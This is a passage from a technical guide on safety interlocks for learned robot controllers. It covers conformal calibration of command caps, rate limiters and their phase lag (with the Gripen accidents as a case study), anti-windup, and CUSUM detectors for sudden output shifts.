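An engineer can also set a cap by looking at the commands that good operation requires. Picking a number by eye is unreliable. Gupta found that one common hand-set limit, on the change between commands, clipped a significant fraction of an expert's own actions. Conformal calibration instead sets a threshold with a stated coverage rate, which is the share of normal examples that should fall within it. For 95 percent coverage, the steps are:

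1. Record demonstrations of the task done well, and set some of them aside for calibration. Gupta splits them 80/20.
2. Choose a score that is higher for more extreme commands. The size of the command is the simplest choice. Another is its distance from the average command in the rest of the demonstrations.
3. Compute the score of each of the n calibration examples and sort the scores from smallest to largest.
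4. Multiply n + 1 by 0.95 and round up. The score at that position in the list is the cap.

With 99 examples, the cap is the 95th smallest score, because (99 + 1) × 0.95 = 95. With 19 examples, it is the largest score. With fewer than 19, the calculated position is past the end of the list, so there is too little data for a 95 percent cap.

The guarantee holds because a new example from the same source as the 99 old ones is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the cap only if it takes one of the top five places, which has a probability of 5 percent. This is true for any data distribution, whereas a rule such as "four standard deviations from the average" has a known coverage only if the data follow a known distribution. In Gupta's test, calibrated limits with a 95 percent target covered 97.9 percent of the held-out data and were 25 percent tighter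 than those from the four-standard-deviation rule.

Coverage describes normal behavior and doesn't measure whether a command at the cap is safe. Coverage below 100 percent also means some false alarms. At 100 commands a second, a cap with 97.9 percent coverage alters about two good commands every second. If each of 14 joints has a separate 95 percent cap and the joints vary independently, all 14 are within their caps only about half the time.

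Commands 10 milliseconds apart are nearly identical, so 1,000 commands from one demonstration are far from 1,000 independent examples. Scoring each demonstration by its largest command avoids this problem. The guarantee then covers whole runs, which is more useful, but it requires at least 19 calibration demonstrations, or 95 demonstrations in total if 20% are set aside for calibration.

The guarantee also fails if the robot's behavior changes after calibration, and installing the cap can cause such a change. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) examines controllers that use a conformal threshold as their safety margin. It constructs an example in which the original controller is always safe, but the new margin changes the controller's behavior so much that the scores in use no longer overlap with the calibration scores, and the new controller can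 violate the guarantee. A cap that rarely intervenes carries less of this risk than one that constantly changes the motion.

In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) calibrate how far a new model may depart from an older one known to be safe. Their tests include answering questions and designing biological molecules, but they do not try the method as a cap on motor commands.

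### Clamping or rejecting

Rejecting every oversized command is often impractical. In *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement*, Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues (2026) ran a learned walking controller on a Unitree H1 humanoid. Although the controller's training had included the robot's torque limits, it exceeded them 8.97 times a second across all joints on the real robot, compared with 3.14 in simulation. An interlock that rejected each of these commands would have interrupted the robot's balancing several times a second. Clamping each command to the limit delivers most of the intended torque and keeps the robot walking.

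The same figures show why an interlock should count its clamps. The rate nearly tripled between simulation and hardware, a sign that the real robot differed from the simulated one, and clamping without a count would have hidden this. The count is most useful when compared with an expected rate. If calibration predicts two clamps in every 100 commands and the interlock records 60, the model, a sensor or the cap itself is probably wrong. The count works better as a check on the equipment than on the task, since Gupta found that violations of a limit on the change between commands predict task failure poorly.

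DAM has a "monitor" mode, which records violations without altering commands, so an engineer can see how often a proposed cap would act before switching it on. It also saves the data from around each violation. When its checks disagree, DAM applies the strictest result, so one rejection overrides any number of clamps. An interlock can also use both responses on a single value, clamping small excesses and rejecting absurd ones. A command of 1.05 for a motor with a limit of 1 may be ordinary overshoot, but a command of 500 is almost certainly a fault, and its direction is as unreliable as its size.

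If a model ends with tanh, a cap at 1 never acts, so the count of clamped commands stays at zero even when the model's outputs are always close to full effort. Counting outputs with magnitude above 0.99 detects this.

### Models that trained without the cap

Capping a learned controller's commands changes the effects they had in training. The few direct measurements suggest that a loose cap does little harm. Gupta ran three models in simulation with and without a toolkit that clips both the commands and the changes between them. With the toolkit, success fell from 58 to 57 percent for one model, from 56.5 to 54.5 percent for another, and from 62 to 56 percent for the third. None of these differences is statistically significant, but the last comparison had only 50 runs on each side, too few to rule out a real loss. All the violations Gupta reports were of the limit on changes, so the experiment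 is weaker evidence about magnitude caps.

A cap can also fail to help. Muraccioli and colleagues tested a version of the H1 controller in 200 simulated trials with demanding speed commands. Without a torque cap, 84 percent of trials ended when a joint violated its limits and 16 percent when parts of the robot collided with each other, after a median of 2.59 seconds. Adding the cap did not change these results, because a permitted torque can still swing a joint too far. A more complex filter, which also enforces joint and collision limits using a model of the robot's motion, eliminated both problems, but the robot still fell over after about 3 seconds.

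How often a cap takes effect can depend on the code between the model and the motor. In *Energy-Efficient Arm Reaching for a Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a trained model sent target positions to a low-level controller, which converted them into torques under a tighter cap than the one used earlier in the project. Raising the controller's gain (how hard it pushes for a given position error) from 30 to 400 made the motors hit their limits far more often. The developers chose a gain of 50, which kept the number of limit hits low without reducing the success rate.

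One remedy is to train with the cap in place. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses the same safety filter in training and on the robot, so the model learns strategies that avoid triggering it. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, training with a filter need not lower the performance a model eventually reaches within the safety limits. The filter still has to stay on after training because, as *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) points out, the safety guarantee applies only to the filtered commands.

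Clipping can disrupt training. Many training methods try random variations of the model's output, drawn from a bell curve around it. *Discrete-Time Hybrid Automata Learning* (2025) explains that if the environment clips these variations and the learning rule does not account for it, the updates push the model further out of range, which leads to more clipping. *Symmetric Behavior Regularized Policy Optimization* (2025) gives a small numerical example with a single action whose best value is near the lower limit. One fitting method left 18.8 percent of the actions out of range and earned a reward of 0.383 after clipping, while another left 3.3 percent out of range and earned 0.703.

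Developers have two common fixes. *Visual Imitation Enables Contextual Humanoid Control* (2025) clips outputs to the allowed range and adds a small training penalty for any amount by which the raw output exceeds it. *One-Step Generative Policies with Q-Learning* (2025) replaces clipping with a smooth function whose output always stays within the range, which stabilizes training.

### Windup

A cap can also disrupt ordinary code that runs before it. Many controllers contain an integrator, a running total of past errors that builds up until the machine reaches its target. If a cap holds the command down, the error persists and the total keeps growing, a problem called windup.

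Suppose an integrator's output is rising by 1 unit per second when it reaches the example actuator's limit of 1. If the machine stays stuck for another 5 seconds, the output reaches 6 while the motor still receives 1. When the machine then passes its target, the error reverses and the output falls by 1 unit per second. The output takes 5 seconds to return to 1, and the motor pushes at full effort in the wrong direction throughout.

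*Constraint-Aware Discrete-Time PID Gain Optimization for Robotic Joint Control Under Actuator Saturation* (2026) calls windup "a routine operating condition" in robotics, where large changes in target often drive motors to their limits.

One cure, conditional integration, freezes the total while the cap is active. Another, back-calculation, feeds the gap between the two commands back into the integrator, as *Simple yet Effective Anti-windup Techniques for Amplitude and Rate Saturation* (2026) describes for an underwater vehicle. The total then changes each second by

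usual change + (command sent − command requested) / T

where T is a time constant that the engineer chooses. In the example, with T at half a second, the request levels off at 1.5 instead of climbing to 6. After the error reverses, it drops below 1 in about a third of a second. In a simulation of a heating or cooling valve, *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) found a long overshoot after a restart without such protection. Back-calculation prevented it, and so did switching the controller off whenever the equipment was off. Neither cure makes the motor stronger: University of Illinois' *Integrator Anti-windup* notes that the response stays slower than it would be without the limit.

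Both fixes require the interlock to report the command it sent. A learned controller also needs this report if it outputs changes in position, as many robot models do, because the program that adds up those changes is an integrator. If the program adds each change to the last requested position, the target can drift far beyond a joint's limit while the clamp holds the joint still. The model must then output a long series of opposite changes before the joint moves again. Adding each change to the last position sent prevents this drift. Römer and colleagues start each new batch of changes from the arm's measured position, which has the same effect.

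## Limiting how fast a command may change

A magnitude cap would let the example actuator go from −1 to +1 in a single control period, because both commands are within range. Such a sudden, full-effort reversal can break a gearbox or tip a robot over. A rate limit spreads the change over time.

### The algorithm

In each control period, the limiter computes

new command = last command sent + requested change, clamped to ±(R × elapsed time)

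where the requested change is the model's new output minus the last command sent, and R is the rate limit. It then stores the result for the next period. On the example actuator, R is 2 units per second, or 0.02 per control period.

A rate limit is very effective against brief faults. If the model outputs 0, then a single faulty 1, then 0 again, the motor receives 0.02 for one period and returns to 0. If the model gets stuck at 1, the motor still reaches full effort, but only after half a second. That delay gives another check or a person time to step in.

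A smoothing filter is not a substitute for a rate limiter. If the command jumps from −1 to +1, the filter from the section on NaN, with α at 0.2, changes its output by 0.4 in the first period, 20 times what the rate limit allows. Like that filter, a rate limiter stores its last output, so the validity check has to come before it.

### What to compare the new command with

Some limiters mistakenly compare the model's new output with its previous output instead of with the last command sent. Suppose the model's output jumps from 0 to 1 and stays there. In the first period, the limiter measures a change of 1 and sends 0.02. In the second period, the output has not changed, so the limiter passes it through, and the command to the motor jumps from 0.02 to 1, 10 milliseconds later than it would have jumped without the limiter.

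If the commands are target positions, the limiter can instead cap how far each new target is from the joint's measured position. This helps when something blocks the joint. A position-controlled motor pushes harder as the gap between target and position grows, and a limiter that starts from the last target sent lets that gap widen every period. Starting from the measured position keeps the gap within the change allowed in one period. However, the joint may move more slowly than intended. If it covers only a third of the distance to its target in each period, it moves at a third of the rate limit. A glitch in the position sensor also directly affects the command.

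Whichever value the limiter stores, it needs a sensible one at startup. If an arm is resting at 1.2 radians and the limiter's stored target starts at 0, the first command will make the arm lunge toward 0. The same problem arises when a backup controller returns control to the model.

### Limits per step and limits per second

A limit of 0.02 units per step equals 2 units per second only if the loop runs 100 times a second. The limit falls to 1 unit per second if an overloaded computer slows the loop to 50 steps a second, and rises to 4 if someone later speeds the loop up to 200.

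Limits taken from demonstrations have this weakness too. Gupta sets each joint's limit at the 99th percentile of the changes between consecutive commands in the demonstrations. If the demonstrations contain 50 commands a second and the robot receives 100, those limits allow twice the demonstrated speed.

Multiplying R by the measured elapsed time keeps the limit the same at any loop speed, but after a half-second stall it allows a change of 1 unit in a single step, which is half the actuator's range. The limiter should therefore cap the elapsed time at one or two normal loop periods. It also needs a clock that never runs backward, because a correction to the computer's time of day could otherwise make the elapsed time negative.

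### When a second clamp is necessary

If a single motor's last command and its new target are both within the allowed range, a rate-limited step toward the target also stays within range, because the new command lies between those two values. UniLab can therefore safely apply the range clamp first and the rate limit second.

Gupta's toolkit clips a command to the allowed range, limits its change and then clips it again, because limiting the change can push the command out of range. With fixed limits on each joint, this can happen only if the last command was already out of range. The limiter may have started from a measured position outside the range, or the range may have narrowed while the machine was running. Suppose the cap drops from 1 to 0.5 while the motor is at 1. The rate limit alone would take a quarter of a second to bring the command down to 0.5. A second clip brings it down immediately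 but breaks the rate limit. An engineer has to decide beforehand which limit to break. If the cap dropped because a person came close, the rate limit is probably the right one to break.

A cap on the norm can also require a second clamp after the rate limit. Suppose the cap is 1, the last command was (0.8, 0.6), the target is (0, 1), and each component may change by 0.4. The last command and the target both have a norm of 1, but limiting each component separately gives (0.4, 1), whose norm is 1.08. Shrinking both components of the change by the same factor instead gives (0.4, 0.8), which is within the cap because it lies on the straight line between two allowed commands.

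### The lag in a feedback loop

A rate limit delays the machine's response, and in a feedback loop this delay can cause oscillation. A short calculation gives the size of the delay.

Suppose the model's output is a sine wave with amplitude A and angular frequency ω, which is 2π times the number of cycles per second. Its maximum rate of change is Aω. If Aω is no more than the rate limit R, the limiter does nothing. If Aω is greater than R, the command sent falls behind the model's output on the steep parts of the wave. According to the National Research Council's *Details of Aircraft-Pilot Coupling Examples* (1997), limiting is fully developed once Aω exceeds 1.862 times R. The command sent is then a triangle wave, always rising or falling at R.

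Klyde and Mitchell, in *Investigating the Role of Rate Limiting in Pilot-Induced Oscillations*, derive the triangle's size and delay. Half a cycle lasts π/ω seconds. In that time the command sent travels from its lowest point to its highest at rate R, a distance of πR/ω. Its amplitude is half of that:

amplitude = πR / (2ω)

The command sent keeps rising as long as the model's output is above it, and turns around when the two meet. At an angle φ past its own peak, the model's output has fallen to A cos φ. Setting this equal to the triangle's peak gives the lag:

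φ = arccos(πR / (2Aω))

The result is exact for a software limiter with no other delays. On the example actuator, with A = 1, R = 2 and one cycle per second, ω is 2π. The amplitude is 0.5, half that of the model's command, and the lag is arccos(0.5), or 60 degrees, which is a sixth of a cycle, or 167 milliseconds.

| Requested amplitude at 1 cycle per second | Amplitude sent | Lag | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
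| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0° | 0 ms |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 34° | 93 ms |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 51° | 143 ms |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 60° | 167 ms |

Beyond a certain point, a larger request produces no more motion, only more delay.

If a correction arrives half a cycle late, it pushes in the same direction as the error it was supposed to cancel, and the swings can grow. A loop's phase margin is the extra lag it can tolerate before this happens. *Rate limiters with phase compensation in JAS 39 Gripen* (Rundqwist, Stahl-Gunnarsson and Enhagen, 1997) gives 45 degrees as typical for a modern unstable fighter, so a lag of 60 degrees would exceed it. The limiter also shrinks the correction, which steadies some loops, but Klyde and Mitchell consider the lag dominant.

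Rate limiting can reduce the phase margin abruptly. The National Research Council gives the example of a pilot doing a precise task in an aircraft that handles very well, with a phase margin of 25 degrees. If the pilot's inputs are just below the point where limiting starts, making them 10 to 20 percent larger can remove the entire margin, which is like suddenly adding 0.12 seconds of delay.

A flight test of the F-14 shows that cautious testing can miss this problem. The National Research Council's *Varieties of Aircraft-Pilot Coupling Experience* (1997) quotes an account of a backup control system that cut the maximum rate of the tail surfaces from 35 to 10 degrees per second. The team knew the risk and approached a tanker aircraft in small steps. The F-14 handled perfectly until it was about 5 feet from the refueling basket. When the probe made contact, the aircraft pitched so violently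 that it ended up above the tanker's tail, banked at 90 degrees, before the probe came loose. Recordings from a later flight with a similar event showed that the pilot's inputs had tripled in the last seconds before contact, which required the tail to move faster than it had in the gentler part of the approach.

### The Gripen accidents

The JAS 39 Gripen, a Swedish fighter made by Saab, is aerodynamically unstable, so a computer constantly moves its control surfaces to keep it steady. The pilot's commands go to the same surfaces.

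According to Aeroseum's *The Gripen*, the first Gripen prototype began to swing violently from side to side as it came in to land from its sixth flight on February 2, 1989, and crashed. On August 8, 1993, a production Gripen flown by the same test pilot also went out of control and crashed at the Stockholm Water Festival. Sweden's accident investigation board, SHK, attributed both crashes to deficiencies in the control system.

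SHK's *Rapport ML 1993:3* (1993) reconstructs the second accident. The pilot briefly moved the stick all the way to the right to come out of a slow left turn. The aircraft rolled faster than in rehearsal and went about 20 degrees past level. He corrected to the left and forward, and the control surfaces began moving at their maximum rate. The aircraft then responded later and later to the stick, so each correction took effect too late and the next had to be bigger. When he pulled back hard, the delayed stabilizing commands happened to push the same way, and the nose shot up. The stabilizing system then needed to move the surfaces faster than they could go. The Gripen was uncontrollable about 2.5 seconds after leaving the turn. The pilot ejected unhurt, and the aircraft fell on an island in the middle of the city. About 15 people on the ground reported injuries, most of them minor.

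According to an analysis quoted by the National Research Council, the effective delay between stick input and pitch response was less than 100 milliseconds before rate limiting and around 800 milliseconds during it.

Saab already knew much of this. In its simulations of landings, the aircraft became very hard to control if the wing surfaces spent more than about 2 percent of the time at their maximum rate. Its engineers also knew that a pilot could make the aircraft stall, but they assumed that none would steer that way. SHK found this assumption reasonable, but thought the known effects of rate limiting should have prompted a deeper analysis. The cockpit had a warning for rate limiting, but it appeared too late for the pilot to do anything about it. To reduce false alarms, the developers had delayed all warnings by about a second without studying the effect on each one.

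Rate limiting was not the only factor. The production aircraft was lighter than the prototypes, and its stick was easier to move and could command a faster roll. Cause and effect are also hard to separate in such accidents, because any large, fast oscillation will drive the surfaces to their limits. Every catastrophic case reviewed in AGARD's *Flight Vehicle Integration Panel Workshop on Pilot Induced Oscillations* (1995) involved actuator rate limiting, but that alone doesn't show that the limiting came first. Klyde and Mitchell conclude that it can trigger an oscillation, result from one, or occur without one. The order is fairly clear in the 1993 crash, because SHK found that the surfaces reached their maximum rate before the oscillation built up.

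A rate limit can even improve handling. Klyde and Mitchell describe flight tests in which US Air Force test pilots flew an aircraft with simulated rate limits from 10 to 157 degrees per second. One responsive configuration got a better handling score with a limit of 20 degrees per second than with no limit, because the limit made it less abrupt. The pilot could control it with small, short inputs that seldom reached the limit.

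An ordinary rate limiter lags because its output keeps moving in the old direction until it meets the request. To remedy this, Saab used a phase-compensated limiter, which reverses almost as soon as the request does. *Rate limiters with phase compensation in JAS 39 Gripen* reports that this greatly improves stability margins. In the patent *Method and apparatus for phase compensation in a vehicle control system*, the system filters the difference between the limiter's input and output, then subtracts the result from the incoming request. Flight International reported that the Gripen's revised software, with 11 filters, had completed 30 test flights and eliminated the delay when the pilot quickly reversed the stick. An interlock using this method needs extra code with its own memory, which is harder to check than a single clamp.

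### What carries over to learned controllers

The mechanism behind these accidents does not require a human pilot. SHK describes a pilot in such an oscillation as merely a machine element in the control loop. *Nonlinear effects of actuator rate and acceleration limits on closed-loop systems* uses equations that include no pilot to derive conditions under which these limits can make a feedback loop jump from one size of oscillation to another.

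A learned controller that reacts to fresh sensor readings is also part of a feedback loop. If its corrections took effect immediately in training, a limiter on the real machine adds a delay the controller has never encountered. The error persists, so the model outputs a larger correction, and the lag grows as in the table. SHK says a pilot can break the cycle only by letting go of the stick, but a model keeps producing commands until something outside it intervenes.

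How likely this is depends on the task. Gupta found no significant loss of success in simulated trials that involved limiting thousands of excessive changes, but the tasks were pushing an object across a surface and passing a cube between two arms. A walking humanoid is closer to the Gripen in that it falls over if a correction is late, which neither of the machines in those trials does.

Engineers can measure how much delay a model tolerates by adding delay in simulation, one control period at a time, until the machine starts to oscillate. If that happens at 100 milliseconds, a limiter that can add 167 milliseconds is dangerous. The F-14 test suggests including hard shoves and abrupt changes of target, since gentle motion may never reach the limit. Training the model with the limiter in place also helps, as it does with a magnitude cap. A model that receives its own previous output should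 get the limited command instead, or it has no direct information about how far the motor command has fallen behind its output.

Counting how often the limiter acts is useful for the same reasons as counting clamps, but any alarm based on the count has to be quick, because a warning delayed by a second is of little use in an accident that takes 2.5 seconds.

### Emergencies and asymmetric limits

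A limiter cannot distinguish a faulty jump from a necessary one. Suppose a small vehicle uses the example actuator, with −1 as full braking at 8 meters per second squared, and is coasting at 15 meters per second when a child steps out. With immediate full braking, it stops in 14.1 meters. With the rate limit, the brakes take half a second to reach full force, and the vehicle needs 17.7 meters. The limit delays a swerve more because the steering has to reverse. Steering fully one way, then fully the other and back to center takes at least two seconds.

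One answer is to set different limits for increasing and decreasing effort. If the example actuator can add effort at 2 units per second but remove it at 10, it goes from +1 to 0 in 0.1 seconds and from 0 to −1 in 0.5 seconds. A full reversal then takes 0.6 seconds instead of 1. On many cars, openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, lets steering torque fall faster than it rises.

However, less effort is not always safer. An arm holding a heavy part will drop it if the torque disappears too quickly. With brakes, more force is usually safer, so the limit should allow force to build quickly and release slowly. An engineer has to work out the safe direction for each actuator. Some have none, such as a drone's rotor, where either too much or too little thrust can cause a crash.

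Another answer is an emergency action that bypasses the limiter, such as UniLab's operator stop. The bypass should trigger only a fixed action like full braking. If it passed any command the model produced, a faulty model could avoid the rate limit.

The limit can also be higher. To follow a full-size swing of one cycle per second without lag, the example actuator would need a limit of 2π, or about 6.3 units per second. A stuck output would then reach full effort from rest in 0.16 seconds instead of 0.5. A higher R lets the actuator react faster but leaves less time to catch a fault.

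### Smoothness penalties in training

Developers can also make a model's commands smoother by training it to avoid large changes. A common method subtracts a penalty from the model's reward in each control period:

penalty = λ × (new command − previous command)²

where λ sets how much smoothness matters. With λ at 0.1, a jump from −1 to +1 costs 0.4 points. Spreading the same change over 100 steps of 0.02 costs only 0.004, so training favors the gradual version.

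The penalty discourages sudden changes but doesn't prevent them, because training can still favor a change that avoids a larger penalty. If a fall loses 10 points and only a sudden full reversal prevents it, training will favor the reversal. That may well be the right behavior, and a hard limit would block it. But nothing restricts such jumps to real emergencies, and the penalty applies only during training, so a strange camera image or a faulty sensor reading can still produce a full reversal on the real machine.

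The two methods work well together because a model trained to output smooth commands rarely reaches the rate limit, so the limiter seldom adds lag. The limiter still bounds the jumps that training failed to prevent.

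## Detecting sudden shifts in the output

A rate limiter slows every jump in the command in the same way, whether the model is reacting to an obstacle or has broken down. A shift detector leaves the command unchanged and treats the jump as evidence that the model may have broken down. If enough evidence builds up, the detector raises an alarm, and the interlock can then warn an operator or trip.

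The detector has to read the model's raw output, because the rate limiter turns a jump of 1 into 50 steps of 0.02, which look like an ordinary smooth movement.

### Signals of a shift

The simplest signal is the step-to-step difference, the new output minus the previous one. For a command with several components, the detector can use the norm of the differences.

Jerk is the third derivative of position, or how quickly the acceleration changes. If the commands are positions, a program estimates jerk by taking differences three times. If they are speeds, twice is enough. Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SEAM*, work with a simulated arm whose commands are mostly hand speeds, and compute the jerk at each step as the norm of

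next command − 2 × current command + previous command

A direction reversal occurs when a joint's command switches from rising to falling, or from falling to rising. Gupta defines the reversal rate as the share of steps and joints at which "the action changes sign". In one of Gupta's tasks, the commands are coordinates from 0 to 512, which never change sign, so the measure only makes sense there if it is applied to the change from one command to the next.

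The similarity of successive changes is the cosine of the angle between one change and the next. It is 1 if the command keeps moving in the same direction, 0 if it turns by a right angle and −1 if it reverses. If the model repeats a command exactly, the formula divides 0 by 0 and gives NaN, so the code must skip those steps.

Three output sequences for the example actuator show how the signals differ:

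| Output | Differences | Third differences | Reversals | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp: 0, 0.02, 0.04, 0.06, 0.08 | 0.02 each time | 0 | None | 1 |
| Chatter: 0, 0.02, 0, 0.02, 0 | 0.02, alternating in sign | 0.08, alternating in sign | Every step | −1 |
| Jump: 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 | A single 1 | 1, −2, 1 | None | Undefined |

The rate limiter passes both the ramp and the chatter unchanged because no step exceeds 0.02. Only the other signals distinguish the ramp from the chatter. Jerk also magnifies small fluctuations. In the chatter, steps of 0.02 produce third differences of 0.08.

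### The CUSUM detector

One large value is weak evidence, because every signal fluctuates. CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", is a method from the 1950s that adds up evidence over time, and Gupta's toolkit includes it. Conformal calibration first sets a threshold that a share α of normal steps should exceed. The flag for a step is 1 if the signal exceeds the threshold and 0 if it does not. The detector then updates a running score S in every control period:

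S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + flag − α)

It raises an alarm when S exceeds a limit h.

With α = 0.05 and h = 2, each flag adds 0.95 to S and each normal step subtracts 0.05. Three flags in a row take S to 0.95, 1.90 and 2.85, which raises the alarm. Any three flags within 19 control periods also raise it. After a single flag, S returns to 0 in 19 normal steps, or 0.19 seconds on the example actuator.

A simpler rule is to raise an alarm only after several abnormal steps in a row. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to a monitor that reads a model's internal activity instead of its commands. The monitor raises an alarm once its score has stayed above the threshold for three frames. One normal frame resets the count, whereas CUSUM keeps most of the evidence.

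These settings are a poor choice for triggering a trip. In normal operation, the flags add an average of 0.05 per step and the formula subtracts 0.05, so S rises and falls at random with no tendency to return to 0. If 5 percent of steps are flagged at random, S exceeds 2 about once every 120 steps, or every 1.2 seconds on the example actuator.

The amount subtracted can differ from the share of normal steps that are flagged. If the detector subtracts 0.2 per step and the threshold h stays the same, three flags in a row still raise the alarm (0.8, 1.6, 2.4), but random false alarms fall to about one every 2,100 steps. Raising h to 4 as well puts false alarms more than an hour apart, but the detector then needs six flags in a row, or 60 milliseconds.

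All these figures assume that flags are independent, but real flags cluster because one quick, harmless movement can stay above the threshold for many control periods. Gupta cites formal bounds on CUSUM's false alarms but does not report a test of the detector, so an engineer would have to measure the false alarm rate on recordings of normal runs.

### How well the signals predict failure

Gupta tested the signals themselves on three models in simulation. VQ-BeT builds its movements from a learned table of typical ones. Diffusion Policy refines random noise into a sequence of commands in many small steps. ACT predicts a short sequence of commands at once. VQ-BeT and Diffusion Policy pushed an object across a surface, and ACT passed a cube between two arms with 14 joints in total.

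Gupta reports a study of 450 episodes, 200 each for the first two models and 50 for ACT. There were another 450 with enforcement, the toolkit's clipping, switched on.

The table gives each signal's AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen failed episode has a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. "Velocity violations" are command-to-command changes larger than the limit, the same events a rate limiter acts on.

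| | VQ-BeT | Diffusion Policy | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction reversals | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| Similarity of successive changes | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Jerk | 0.88 | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| Velocity violations | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| Episodes used for these scores | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Success without enforcement | 56.5% | 58% | 62% |
| Success with enforcement | 54.5% | 57% | 56% |

Reversals predicted failure best for all three models. Gupta's explanation is that a model that keeps changing direction is not making progress. Jerk worked well only for VQ-BeT. Its score of 0.41 for Diffusion Policy has a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.30 to 0.54, so jerk may not help predict that model's failures.

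Velocity violations were the weakest of these signals for VQ-BeT and ACT, and tied with jerk as the weakest for Diffusion Policy, where episodes with more violations were slightly more likely to succeed. Gupta attributes this to the larger, more confident movements in successful runs. A rate limiter is still useful for protecting the machine.

The scores also cover whole episodes, whereas a live detector has to decide partway through. A failed run may dither long after the task is lost, which would raise its reversal rate without giving an earlier warning.

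Gupta lists further limits. All the experiments ran in simulation and covered only three of eleven known model types, with one model of each type. Some differences may therefore be specific to the model rather than its type. ACT also had a different task from the other two models, so the comparison of jerk scores can't separate the effect of the model from that of the task. The models have only 37.5 to 262 million parameters, while pi0.5, a current VLA, has 3.6 billion.

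### Why smooth models fail smoothly

Diffusion Policy learns to produce sequences that resemble its demonstrations, which are mostly smooth. Its refining process smooths a sequence whether or not the sequence leads to the right place, so when the model is wrong, the robot tends to glide to the wrong spot or slow down. VQ-BeT has to switch between entries in its table, and each switch can make the output jump. Its jerk was 2.7 times that of Diffusion Policy on the same task, and it exceeded the limit on changes 2.4 times as often.

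Without enforcement, ACT failed in 38 percent of its episodes, mostly because it issued commands that were physically reasonable but did not accomplish the task. Gupta warns that newer models, which reason in words before they generate a movement, can produce a valid path to the wrong target. A check on commands alone cannot detect this error, because the commands are wrong only in relation to the scene and the instruction.

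A model can still be smooth within each sequence but erratic from one sequence to the next. Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, tested a detector for this on pi0.5, which also refines noise into commands, and on a smaller VLA. Each new sequence overlaps the unexecuted part of the previous one, and the detector measures how far the two disagree there. On six real-world tasks, its score for separating failures from successes (the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect) ranged from 0.60 to 1.00. It did best where the robot made rapid, jerky movements in unfamiliar situations. Seligmann and colleagues say their method can miss a model that confidently stops or ignores its instruction, even with a second detector that reads the model's internal activity. The Sentinel monitor in Agia (2026), *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, pairs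 a similar consistency check with a check for lack of progress.

Other results also suggest that output signals help mainly with jittery failures. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (2025) found that several scores from trained networks did better overall than a measure of smoothness, and suggests that smoothness is most useful when an unfamiliar scene makes the robot jitter. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) blocked part of OpenVLA's camera image and looked for early signs of failure. The variation in the model's commands under small changes to the image had an AUROC of 0.496, no better than chance. A simple classifier using the model's internal activity reached 0.972, although its training and test runs shared tasks and starting positions.

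### Why "no significant drop" does not mean no cost

None of the drops in success with enforcement is statistically significant. Gupta describes the result as enforcement without degradation, but an experiment this small could easily miss a real drop.

At 95 percent confidence, the margins of error are about 10 points either way for VQ-BeT and Diffusion Policy and 19 for ACT, so ACT's drop of 6 points is compatible with anything from a true loss of 25 points to a gain of 13. An experiment would need roughly 1,500 episodes in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true drop from 58 to 53 percent. It could need fewer if it compared runs with the same starting conditions and counted how many changed from success to failure.

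The experiment also gives no evidence of how disruptive a shift detector would be when it trips. Enforcement clipped commands and let the robot continue, whereas a false trip would stop the task.

### False alarms at the seams between chunks

Many robot models are too slow to run in every control period, so they predict a short sequence of commands, called a chunk, at a time. The robot carries out part of the chunk and then switches to a new one. The command can jump when it switches, even if the model is working well.

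*Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) explains why a controller's output can shift suddenly from one chunk of actions to the next. Suppose a robot can reach its goal by going over or under an obstacle. The current chunk goes over it. The model generates the next chunk from fresh random noise, and this one happens to go under. Either plan would work, but switching between them midway demands a very high acceleration. Averaging the two reduces the acceleration but can send the robot between them, where the obstacle is.

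Delay makes the mismatch worse because the robot keeps moving while the model computes. Agouzoul (2026) simulated this with a small VLA in *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models*. When the robot switched to each new chunk as soon as it arrived, success fell from about 61 percent with no delay to 10 to 12 percent with a delay of 20 control steps. Jumps between chunks were only one cause, since the model was also working from outdated images and could not correct a chunk in progress.

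Seams are rough in successful runs too. Zhan and colleagues tested pi0.5 on ten simulated tasks, where it succeeded 94.8 percent of the time. Its average jerk was 0.195 at the seams and 0.094 elsewhere. In *VioLA* (2026), a humanoid's model produced sharp spikes near the seams even when the robot stood still. The spikes were in the model's compressed code for body motion, so the joint commands may have jumped less.

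This regular pattern is a serious problem for a CUSUM detector. In Zhan and colleagues' tests, the robot switched chunks every 10 commands. If each seam causes one flag and α = 0.05, S gains 0.95 at the seam and loses 0.45 over the next nine steps, so it passes the limit of h = 2 at the fourth seam. The problem is worse with jerk. A single jump produces three abnormal third differences in a row, as the table of sequences shows, so one seam can raise the alarm.

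Successful runs of the model are a better source of calibration data than human demonstrations, which have no seams between chunks. A threshold taken from demonstrations may flag every seam, even when the model is working properly. The detector can also use a separate threshold for the first few steps of each chunk, if the program signals when a chunk begins. Seligmann and colleagues instead look for shifts that persist, because a model sometimes changes its plan in successful runs too. They smooth their score so heavily that each new measurement contributes only a tenth of it, which delays the alarm.

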